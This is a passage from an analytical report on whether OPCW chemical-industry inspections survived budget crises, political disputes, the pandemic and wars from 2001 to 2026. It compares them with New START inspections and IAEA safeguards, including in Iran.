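Poor planning caused most of the shortage. The Secretariat budgeted for dues from 30 states that had not paid for at least two years, although those states owed less than $1 million altogether. It also overestimated the reimbursements every year, partly because states with chemical weapons destroyed them more slowly than they had predicted. It sent invoices late, some with mistakes, and underestimated its staff costs. By 2002 it faced a deficit of more than $5.2 million in a budget of about $54 million.

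A deficit of a tenth was enough to stop half the industry inspections because salaries took up about 75 percent of the budget, and the OPCW could not quickly stop paying its staff. The deficit equaled almost two-fifths of the rest of its spending, which included inspectors' travel.

While the OPCW was running out of money, the United States led a campaign to remove its Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil. It accused him of mismanagement and of trying to interfere with the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. Bustani had encouraged Iraq to join the Convention, which would have given OPCW inspectors a role there. Members voted to remove him in April 2002, and the United States invaded Iraq 11 months later.

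The shortage probably did not result from the quarrel over Bustani, and more likely helped cause it by giving his opponents evidence of mismanagement. The OPCW had overspent by more than $2.8 million in 2000 and fallen far short of its inspection plan in 2001, before members voted on his removal. The State Department also provided an extra $2 million in 2002, partly to restore inspections.

The auditors could not interview most of the officials they wanted to see or check the financial data independently, because the OPCW and the State Department restricted their access during their visit to The Hague. The State Department agreed that the OPCW had serious budget problems but called the auditors' account of them incomplete.

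It is also unclear exactly how long the cuts lasted. The Secretariat planned to leave 33 posts vacant in 2003, including 22 in inspection and verification, so some effects probably continued into that year. India and Britain received more industry inspections a year in 2003–2007 than before.

### Salisbury and the power to name attackers

In 2018 the OPCW's members had a much more serious political dispute, but this time the organization had enough money. In March, Britain accused Russia of the Novichok attack in Salisbury. In June, a special session of the Conference overrode objections from Russia, Syria's ally, and told the Secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, the OPCW's fact-finding mission there could establish whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible.

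The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team for this work. By January 2026 it had issued five reports covering seven incidents, according to the OPCW. In the latest, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a cylinder of toxic chemical on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2018, the same number as in 2017 and 2019. Britain, one of the two main parties to the Salisbury dispute, received slightly more industry inspections a year in 2015–2019 than in the seven years before. These figures are good evidence that the disputes did not disrupt the program as a whole.

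The evidence about Russia is weaker. The worldwide totals do not show Russian inspections separately, and the Secretariat could have replaced any that Russia blocked with inspections elsewhere. An annual table for Russia like the ones that Britain and India publish would show whether inspections there continued.

### How Syria obstructed inspectors

Syria obstructed the inspectors who were investigating its weapons. From April 2021 it refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the team checking its declaration, although the expert had been to Syria more than 20 times. When the Secretariat proposed meeting in Lebanon instead, Syria said it would attend only if the OPCW left the expert out, the OPCW reported in July 2022.

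In April 2021 the Conference had also suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW because Syria had not done what the Executive Council demanded in July 2020. Syria may have been retaliating for the suspension, but the team's work had stalled in a similar way between June 2016 and April 2019, before any suspension. The team later returned to Syria and held three rounds of talks there in 2024.

Syria refused to deal with the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which first entered the country in February 2025, after President Assad had fled. But it let other OPCW inspectors into the two sites of its government research center, where they had carried out 11 rounds of inspections by November 2024, according to the OPCW.

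A government quarreling with the OPCW can therefore admit some inspectors and keep out the ones who threaten it most. Syria kept out people investigating its weapons program, but not teams visiting commercial plants. If inspectors found something incriminating at a declared chemical plant, the host government would have the same reason to refuse visas to follow-up teams.

The suspension also removed a possible way out of the impasse. Fernando Arias, Director-General until July 2026, said he could not justify traveling to a country that the Conference had deprived of its rights. He invited Syria's foreign minister to meet him in The Hague or another agreed place, but the two sides never settled on a meeting.

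The 2021 suspension's effect on plant inspections cannot be measured, because the pandemic had already cut inspections to about a third of the usual number.

The dispute over Syria's rights ended in July 2026, when the Executive Council restored them by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) welcomed the result in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

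Members had found it much harder to agree on other subjects, such as who had used chemical weapons. In November 2025 China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Daxue, the head of the Chinese delegation, as saying that the OPCW was becoming politicized and that members were too quick to call for votes. But a month earlier the Council had recommended the budget for 2026 and 2027, including the planned increase in industry inspections, by consensus.

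### The pandemic

The pandemic disrupted industry inspections far more than any of these disputes did. In 2020 the OPCW carried out only 34 percent of its usual 241 inspections. It could move training courses online, but inspectors have to visit a plant to see its reactors and check its stocks.

By 2022 many countries had lifted their restrictions, and the OPCW planned 180 industry inspections. In July, Arias told the Council that inspectors could not complete them all, partly because of China's continuing COVID-19 measures. They completed 160 that year.

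The evidence suggests that China did not use its health rules as an excuse to keep foreign inspectors out of its factories. The rules also stopped visits that China had good reason to want. Inspectors were checking the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China during the Second World War. China wanted Japan to remove these weapons, but the OPCW carried out no inspections of them between March and July 2022 either.

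Money was not the main constraint in these years. The Secretariat expected to cover much of the rise in its 2022 costs with savings from trips it had not been able to make. But travel was becoming much more expensive, and flights to some countries cost several times the original estimate.

The pandemic caused the steep fall in inspections, but the slow recovery was partly due to members' decisions about the program. From 2020 to 2025, the OPCW carried out 528 fewer inspections than its old target. Of that shortfall, 320 came in 2020 and 2021, when travel was hardest. Another 82 came in 2024 and 2025, when inspectors completed every planned inspection but the plan was for only 200 a year.

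After a temporary cut in inspections, members treated the lower number as the new baseline and took years to restore the old one, although none of them had publicly rejected it.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted plant inspections there. That July, Arias said the security situation was affecting the Secretariat's ability to send inspectors to Ukrainian chemical plants. Ukraine had not refused them entry, but the trip was dangerous.

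OPCW teams did visit Ukraine later in the war for other reasons, to train emergency workers and to collect evidence about the use of tear gas near the front line. They went at Ukraine's request, to places it had chosen. The published totals for industry inspections do not show whether visits to Ukrainian plants have resumed.

The number of industry inspections worldwide rose during the war, from 160 in 2022 to 200 in 2024. Arias told the Conference in November 2024 that two members were at war with each other for the first time in the OPCW's history, each accusing the other of using chemical weapons. The number of inspections might have risen faster without the war, but the OPCW reached its target in 2024 and 2025.

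The war also changed who sits on the Executive Council. Interfax-Ukraine's *Україну обрано до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ на 2026–2028 рр* reported that in November 2025 members elected Ukraine, Slovakia and Slovenia to the Council and rejected Russia for the third time in a row. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called this a clear choice to keep a systematic violator of the Convention off its governing body.

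Russia has stayed in the Convention and still makes requests to the OPCW, though a government that keeps losing elections might decide to stop cooperating. In July 2025 it requested a technical visit over what it described as plans to use chemical weapons in the conflict. Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the legal terms in November, including the team's immunities. Between October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors visited a former chemical weapons plant in Russia that had switched to permitted work.

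The visit shows that Russia still admitted some OPCW inspectors in the fourth year of the war, but it is not evidence about commercial plants, because it came under separate rules for former weapons plants. Refusing the inspection would also have drawn attention to Russia's past weapons program while Britain and others were accusing Russia of having a current one.

Conflicts have interrupted the OPCW's work elsewhere too. In 2024 it dropped a planned inspection of a former weapons plant in Iraq because of security restrictions, and it inspected such a plant there more than a year later. It postponed a trip to Syria in July 2025 after air strikes by a neighboring country. In March 2026 seven of its staff were waiting in Damascus until it was safe to return to the Netherlands.

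That month Arias also blamed "operational restrictions in several States Parties" for putting the year's industry inspections at risk. He did not name the countries or describe the restrictions, which could be wartime safety rules or political obstacles. If they are political, outsiders could not detect the problem from the worldwide totals.

### The arrears of 2026

Members should pay their dues at the start of each year, within 30 days of receiving the bill. Most pay late. The OPCW keeps a reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to cover the gap, but it lasts only about five weeks under the best conditions.

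In October 2025, late payments, including some from large contributors, forced the Secretariat to draw on the reserve. Arias told the Conference that the Secretariat had used the whole reserve, though he later said it had withdrawn €3 million. Enough dues arrived at the end of October to keep the OPCW running, and inspectors still completed all 200 of that year's industry inspections.

Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in late November 2026. Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who had succeeded Arias in July, told staff that the largest contributor had not paid in full. She was referring to the United States but did not name it.

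The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), a longer version of the same Reuters report, cited Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons. He estimated that the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution by October. If it paid nothing more before late November, it owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million missing, and other countries owed the rest.

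At the OPCW's average rate of spending, €20 million pays for about 12 weeks of work. The €8 million reserve covered about five of those weeks, but Dallafior told the Conference on 23 November that the OPCW had already spent it. She had ordered every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027.

Press accounts of the pause differ. *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Dallafior as saying both that she had already ordered the pause and that it would happen if the dues did not arrive soon. *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026), from the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, reported a possible suspension from 1 January 2027. Dallafior most likely ordered a pause for December and warned of a longer one if the money had not come by January, but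 neither account is strong enough to prove this.

### Does the pause cover industry inspections?

The halt to operational activities probably covers plant inspections, but the OPCW has not said so explicitly. According to TASS (2026), Dallafior asked all divisions to stop operational activities, and the inspectors belong to one of those divisions. The OPCW also calls inspections "operations" in its own documents. But the examples in her email to staff were training for member states and trips to Syria, not visits to chemical plants.

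In March the Secretariat said that it gave the full industry program the highest priority, which might be a reason to exempt it from a pause. But the regular budget still pays for industry inspections, which is why the Secretariat cut them in 2001. A pause that exempted the 200 trips a year to chemical plants would also save much less money.

Even if inspections stopped completely in December, the OPCW would miss relatively few. If the 210 planned for 2026 were spread evenly over the year, about 17 would fall in December, compared with the 57 missed in 2001. The danger is that the pause could continue into 2027, when the OPCW hopes to return to 241 inspections.

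Members still officially support that target. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero welcomed the return to 241 inspections and the Council's unanimous support for a revised 2027 budget. It also called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. Russia had no vote because it had lost its bids for a Council seat, so the unanimity is not evidence of Russian support.

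The revised budget was on the Conference's agenda for the afternoon of 23 November, according to TASS (2026). Approving it would set the number of plants the Secretariat should inspect but would not provide the money to inspect them. The Council had also unanimously backed the budget for 2026, and a quarter of that money had not arrived by November.

The review of the 2027 program also had to consider where inspectors can go. Danger, travel costs and national restrictions were already threatening the 2026 plan. If the Secretariat responds by moving inspections to cheaper and safer countries, it can reach the agreed total of 241 while some countries get fewer visits than a fair selection would give them. The total would then be a poor measure of how well the inspections cover the world.

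### Why other governments' gifts don't fill the gap

Some governments gave extra money while the OPCW was running out of cash. Britain announced another £350,000 for the OPCW's work in Syria, and Sada El-Balad reported contributions of €1.4 million from Germany and €350,000 from Spain. But donors usually earmark this money for a particular purpose, such as Syria or training, and the Secretariat can't use it for routine plant inspections.

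In 2025 the Council recommended that voluntary contributions cover most of the cost of the work in Syria. This protects the regular budget from an expensive mission. It also means that routine inspections depend on dues, while governments can give extra money to the missions they care about most.

Plant inspections are quiet and technical, which may protect them in political disputes but is a disadvantage when money is short. Donors get more publicity from helping to find hidden bombs in Syria than from helping to confirm that a factory makes the solvent it declared.

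### Is refusing to pay a political act?

The United States has sometimes paid its dues late for administrative reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) explained that the American financial year begins on 1 October and the OPCW's on 1 January. A government that pays its dues from its next financial year's budget will be months late even if it fully supports the organization.

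This explains less of what happened in 2026. The year before, the late money had arrived by the end of October, but in 2026 much of the American contribution was still missing three weeks into November. There were also signs of a wider policy. In *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, Stricker (2026) wrote for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that the restrictions affected two leading nonproliferation agencies. The State Department had said that both advanced American security. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, published that month by Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, Koblentz warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

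HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026), a Japanese news repost, linked the arrears to President Donald Trump's cuts to United Nations bodies, which he has accused of waste. It quoted a State Department spokesperson who would not comment on specific payments to the OPCW but said Washington wanted the organization to fulfill its mission and spend its budget efficiently.

The evidence therefore suggests that the United States made a political decision not to pay, or was at least politically willing to leave the bill unpaid, but the government has not explained why. A delay in Congress or the State Department could still explain some of the non-payment. There is no sign that the government withheld the money because of what inspectors found at an American plant, or to punish China or Russia.

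Not paying its dues would be a poor way for the United States to punish a rival, because it cannot choose which inspections the missing money will stop, and a pause affects plants in Texas as well as in Shandong. But for a government that has lost interest in international organizations, not paying is the easiest way to weaken the inspections. The government does not have to turn back inspectors at the airport or withdraw from the treaty, and it keeps its vote until it owes two full years of dues.

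The 2026 crisis is the strongest counterexample in the record to the idea that inspections can survive political changes inside a powerful member. It is not a clear counterexample to the idea that they can survive a rivalry between two powerful members. For a firm waiting for an inspector, or a government relying on inspections of its neighbor, the result would be the same whether the cause was domestic politics or rivalry.

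### Comparing the causes

| Crisis | What happened to industry inspections | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cash shortage, 2001–02 | 57% of the 2001 plan completed | At least 18 months, probably into 2003 |
| Salisbury and the Syria mandate, 2018 | Full target of 241 met in 2018 and 2019 | No fall in the total |
| Pandemic, from 2020 | About a third of the usual target in 2020 and 2021 | Return to 241 planned for 2027 |
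| Suspension of Syria's rights, 2021–26 | Any effect hidden by the pandemic | Unknown |
| War in Ukraine, from 2022 | Disruption in Ukraine; worldwide total rose | Unknown in Ukraine |
| Unpaid dues, 2026 | Pause in operational activities from 1 December | Unknown |

The worldwide totals roughly suggest that unpaid dues, disease and war disrupted plant inspections, but arguments over chemical weapons did not. Inspectors need money, transport and physical safety to visit a plant, but they can still work while governments disagree about chemical attacks, as Britain and Russia did over who poisoned Sergei Skripal.

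The reading is also too simple in other ways. Late dues in 2025 did not reduce the number of inspections, because the reserve was large enough to cover the delay. War stopped inspectors from reaching some plants but did not reduce the total number of inspections worldwide. The shortage in 2001 came mostly from bad budgeting, and states with long-standing arrears owed less than 2 percent of a year's budget, whereas 24 percent of the budget was missing in 2026.

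Political disputes also affected inspectors directly in Syria, where the disputes were about the very matters being inspected. Routine plant inspections may have avoided such disputes because they had not led to an accusation against a powerful government, rather than because governments respect the difference between routine and political work. The 2018 figures fit both explanations.

War is also hard to separate from politics. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the most extreme form of dispute between two members, and it kept inspectors away from plants that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspectors stayed away for safety reasons, but the danger came from a political decision.

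It is hard to be sure what caused what, because there were few crises and several overlapped. Syria's rights were suspended during the pandemic, and Russia invaded Ukraine while the program was still recovering from the pandemic. In 2026 the program faced unpaid dues, expensive travel and several conflicts at once. If it ends the year below 210 inspections, the total alone will not show how much each problem contributed.

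The clearest test of whether inspections can continue through a political crisis is 2018, when political relations became much worse but inspectors still had money and could travel. The number of inspections did not fall that year, which is some evidence that they can, though from only one case. However, the total could have stayed steady while the places inspectors visited changed, and there is no published annual count of inspections in Russia, the member with the strongest grievance that year. The OPCW could publish one without revealing anything about a particular plant, but it would need Russia's consent.

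## Why the inspections lasted, tested against other inspection systems

The number of chemical plant inspections did not fall in 2018, when Britain and Russia were quarreling over the Salisbury poisoning, but the number alone does not show why. There are at least seven plausible explanations:

- The sites are civilian. Inspectors at a solvent plant learn nothing about the host's armed forces, so the host gives up little by letting them in.
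- Visits follow a quota and carry no accusation. A government can admit a team without conceding anything, while refusing one would look like guilt.
- A standing body with 193 members runs the inspections, so no country can end them by suspending a deal with its rival.
- Accusations go through other channels. Governments fight over chemical attacks in the Executive Council and leave the plant visits alone.
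- Members can trade in chemicals that non-members cannot freely buy, so leaving the treaty would hurt a country's own industry.
- Chemical firms agreed to the rules in advance, so they don't press their governments to obstruct inspectors.
- The visits are too few and too mild to threaten anyone, so no government has needed to stop them.

If the chemical inspections lasted because they were mild, their lasting would be a sign of weakness rather than an achievement. The chemical record alone cannot show why they lasted, because all seven explanations fit it. The nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's bases, and the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs in most of the world, share only some of the features on which those explanations rely.

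### American and Russian inspections under New START

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, the 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Each government could inspect the other 18 times a year, using its own inspectors and choosing the sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, ten of those inspections were at bases with deployed launchers, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads.

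New START inspections began in 2011 and continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the Salisbury poisoning. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In mid-2021 the United States and Russia began discussing how to restart them but could not agree, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia closed its bases to American inspectors. The official reasons, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*, were a ban on Russian aircraft, problems with transit visas and difficulty paying for services abroad. Russia said these left it unable to inspect American bases and gave the United States an unfair advantage. A White House spokesperson replied that inspections "must continue, even where geopolitical tensions are high", the Arms Control Association reported.

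The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* disputes Russia's account because Washington could have made exceptions for treaty inspectors. It gives more weight to a Russian deputy foreign minister's remark that Russia suspended inspections because the United States had given notice that it would carry one out within days.

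In February 2023, Russia formally suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would not resume them unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

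Both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons. The State Department detected no large breach, but it said in three successive annual reports that it could not confirm Russia was under the warhead limit without inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. Thomas Wright, a former White House official, called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension", RFE/RL reported. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later the two countries had not replaced it, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

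### Nuclear safeguards in most countries and in Iran

The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a model for the OPCW, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to make a bomb. The inspectors measure the material, check the layout of each plant and rely on surveillance between visits, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains.

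The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. In most countries these activities cause no dispute. But the agency's safeguards are a poor test of whether inspections can survive rivalry between great powers, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept them. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts those five states under the same inspection rules as its other members.

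Iran is the hardest case for the IAEA. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then kept working there through United Nations sanctions, a 2015 deal that gave them more access, and the American withdrawal from that deal in 2018.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, the agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and decided at the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

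That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed another resolution about its program. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites bombed in 2025. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but never let inspectors see it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency could not say what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium that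 Iran had enriched close to weapons grade.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle.

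The attacks stopped the inspections, and Iran's decisions have since kept most of them from restarting. Iran may also fear that an attacker would learn from an inspection report what had survived. But that fear does not excuse it from its obligations, and other governments cannot rule out that it is hiding material.

### Does it matter that the sites are civilian?

Russia's behavior supports the idea that civilian sites are easier to keep open to inspection. During the war in Ukraine, it barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases but admitted OPCW inspectors to a former chemical weapons plant that had switched to permitted work. The comparison is imperfect because the inspectors, weapons and rules were different.

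In Iran, a site's legal status seems to matter less to whether inspections continue than what the site could contribute to a weapon. Iran has always said that its enrichment plants are civilian, but they are now closed to inspectors. Inspectors still go to the Bushehr power plant, which is much less useful for making a bomb, although it is also easier to visit because it was not bombed.

New START also shows that inspections of military sites can last, since inspectors counted warheads on each other's missiles for nine years.

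### Does a quota without accusations protect the visits?

The OPCW and the IAEA both make routine visits without accusing anyone of a violation, and most governments admit the inspectors without resistance. New START also gave each side a yearly quota of inspections that required no allegation, but Russia refused the American request of August 2022, which seems to have been an ordinary one.

The important difference may be who sends the notice. The American notice came from a government that was arming Ukraine, while a notice from The Hague comes from an organization with no side in the war. For most chemical plants, a weighted draw also picks the site. Both make it easier for a host to treat the visit as routine, although Iran also refused visits from an international agency.

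### Do separate channels keep accusations away from inspectors?

The strongest evidence that routine inspections last better when they are kept separate from accusations comes from Iran, where they were not. The IAEA's inspectors make the routine visits, and its Board uses their findings to decide whether to accuse a government. When the Board passed its resolution in November 2025, Iran could retaliate by canceling the arrangements for routine inspections. At the OPCW, by contrast, Syria refused to deal with the team that identified attackers but still admitted inspectors to its research center.

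New START counts against the explanation. It had a separate forum for disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials met in private and decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two countries had resolved disputes about an earlier treaty, START I, through diplomacy and a similar commission. But the newer commission had not met since October 2021, and a forum for compliance disputes could do little about a quarrel over Ukraine.

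The OPCW's separation of routine inspections from accusations is also less complete than it looks. The same Secretariat would supply the team for a challenge inspection, so a demand to search an American or Chinese chemical firm would tie the two much more closely together. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The routine inspections may therefore have lasted partly because governments never used challenge inspections, the treaty's strongest tool.

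### What a standing body adds

The pandemic gives the best comparison between a standing body and a bilateral deal. In 2020 OPCW inspections fell to about a third of the usual number, but the Secretariat could send out more teams as soon as countries would admit them. New START inspections stopped and could resume only if the United States and Russia agreed on how, and the two were still talking when Russia invaded Ukraine. The inspections never resumed, although neither country withdrew from the treaty.

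A standing body also removes the need for reciprocity. Russia could argue that Americans should not inspect Russian bases because its own inspectors could not reach American ones. If Russia turned away an OPCW team, Britain would have no inspectors of its own to withdraw. Britain could retaliate by closing its plants to inspectors, but that would break its promise to 191 other members as well.

Bilateral treaties rarely use an institution's inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. These figures show which designs governments prefer, but not how long the designs last.

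Iran is the main counterexample. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024 but could not make Iran open a single enrichment plant to inspectors. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later. The IAEA could still limit the damage, because its inspectors kept visiting plants in Japan and Brazil after Iran shut them out. That would do little to reassure a government that mainly wants to know what its rival is doing.

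Size alone does not guarantee that a body can act, either. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to its lists. The OPCW can decide by vote over a member's objections. China has complained that it does so too often, China Daily reported. Voting prevents deadlock, but it may also give the losing side a reason to cooperate less.

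*OPCW missions and resilience*, an article by the protective equipment seller Ouvry, attributes the OPCW's stability to its institutions, near-universal membership and independent checks, but does not test this claim. The article also notes that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. That treaty has well over 100 members, but its wide membership did not stop these countries from leaving when they wanted the weapons back.

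### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The chemical treaty has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 29 April 2000, three years after it took effect. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government certifies that the buyers will use them for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. The certificate must also state the quantities, the uses, and the buyers' names and addresses.

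Members later agreed to exempt consumer goods and mixtures containing no more than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 ingredient such as thiodiglycol, or 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

An ink maker in Israel, which has not ratified the treaty, therefore can't import a drum of pure thiodiglycol from any of the 193 members, but it can import finished ink that contains a little of the chemical. If the Egyptian government signs a certificate, a cosmetics firm in Egypt can import triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical that is found in many creams and is also used to make a mustard agent.

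These limits give a country with a large chemical industry a good reason to stay in the treaty. But they apply only to non-members, so they do less to make members cooperate with inspections. A member that issues visas late or disputes every request keeps all its trading rights unless the other members agree to punish it. Some governments also find the limits bearable, since Israel and Egypt have stayed outside the treaty for 29 years.

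Nuclear trade is more closely tied to inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may export reactor fuel to a state without nuclear weapons only if the fuel is subject to safeguards. Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, which may be another reason Iran still admits inspectors there.

Iran accepted extra inspections in its 2015 nuclear deal in return for relief from sanctions. When the United States left the deal and restored sanctions, Iran complied for a while and then cut back, as Wasil and colleagues describe. But IAEA inspections continued, so the reward seems to have mattered more for the extra access than for the basic system. New START's inspections lasted nine years without any trade benefits.

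### The firms' agreement

Chemical companies' support helped get the treaty through the US Senate, while the drug companies' opposition helped weaken the biological protocol.

Nuclear safeguards offer some support for this explanation. Baker finds that negotiators on nuclear verification had to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption and preserve their industries' ability to compete. A system that met some of those demands has lasted in most countries with nuclear plants.

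But industry's agreement does not explain what happens to inspections when governments are in dispute. New START inspectors visited military bases, where firms had no say, and Iran's enrichment plants belong to the state. In both cases the government, not the site's operator, decided to keep inspectors out. The firms' agreement probably made chemical inspections easier to start and run, but a firm cannot admit inspectors whom its government won't let into the country.

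### Did the inspections last because they were weak?

Perhaps governments tolerate the inspections because they have nothing to fear from them. The average plant making unlisted chemicals has about a 3 percent chance of being inspected each year. OPCW inspectors seldom take samples, and no routine inspection has led to an accusation against a powerful state.

The comparisons give this argument some support. Iran admits inspectors to a power plant but not to the places that might show what happened to its enriched uranium. Syria refused a visa to the lead expert checking its weapons declaration but let other teams in. These governments seem to have allowed the inspections that were least likely to find something damaging.

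Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 is an even better example. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite IAEA inspections, because safeguards then focused on declared facilities and were bad at detecting secret ones. Iraq had little reason to turn the inspectors away, and their regular, calm visits falsely reassured other governments. OPCW plant inspections also depend on declarations, so they could fail in the same way.

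Mildness cannot be the whole explanation, because some demanding inspections have lasted too. The IAEA averages more than two verification activities a year for each facility, while the OPCW visits only about 4 percent of its listed sites a year, a rate nearly 60 times lower. The two organizations count different things, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Iran also kept admitting inspectors for more than 20 years after its secret program was exposed, even though their findings led to sanctions.

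Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles were even more intrusive. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Those inspections ended in 2001, but American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009. This is evidence that states can accept constant monitoring, but not that the monitoring would survive a crisis, because relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good for much of that time.

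A mild system can become a stronger one, which is the best reply to the charge of weakness. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. After Iraq, governments greatly strengthened the safeguards, partly by making it easier to investigate undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version of the safeguards.

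The inspectors in Iraq failed in their main task, but the agency already had staff, legal powers and working relations with governments when its members decided to demand more. Building these after the scandal would probably have taken longer. So an inspection system that finds nothing for years can be worth keeping, if its members are willing to strengthen it when they learn that it has missed something.

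So far the chemical system gives this reply only limited support. It added inspections of plants that make unlisted chemicals in 2000 and improved its selection methods in 2008, but its yearly inspection target has not risen since 2014. The bombs found in Syria might push members to tighten the rules, as Iraq did for the IAEA, but members could treat Syria as a special case.

The great powers have probably tolerated the chemical inspections so far in large part because the inspections are mild. The nuclear cases show that mildness need not be the only reason, but they do not show that China, Russia or the United States would keep admitting chemical inspectors who had found evidence of a violation.

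### What so few cases can show

The table simplifies the cases, and some of its entries are debatable.

| Feature | OPCW plant inspections | New START | IAEA safeguards, most countries | IAEA safeguards, Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, according to Iran |
| Routine visits without accusation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standing international body | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
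| Accusations handled separately | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Trade benefits from taking part | Yes | No | Yes | Reduced by sanctions |
| Firms accepted the rules | Yes | No firms involved | Mostly | State runs the plants |
| Few and mild visits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Result | Continued, with interruptions | Stopped in 2020, expired in 2026 | Continued | Mostly stopped since June 2025 |

Seven features that can each be present or absent give 128 possible combinations, but the table covers only four cases. The OPCW and New START differ in six of the seven features, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

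The two IAEA columns are the most useful to compare, because the agency and the basic rules are the same. But the table leaves out the biggest difference between Iran and the other countries, which is that Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium and two enemies bombed the country.

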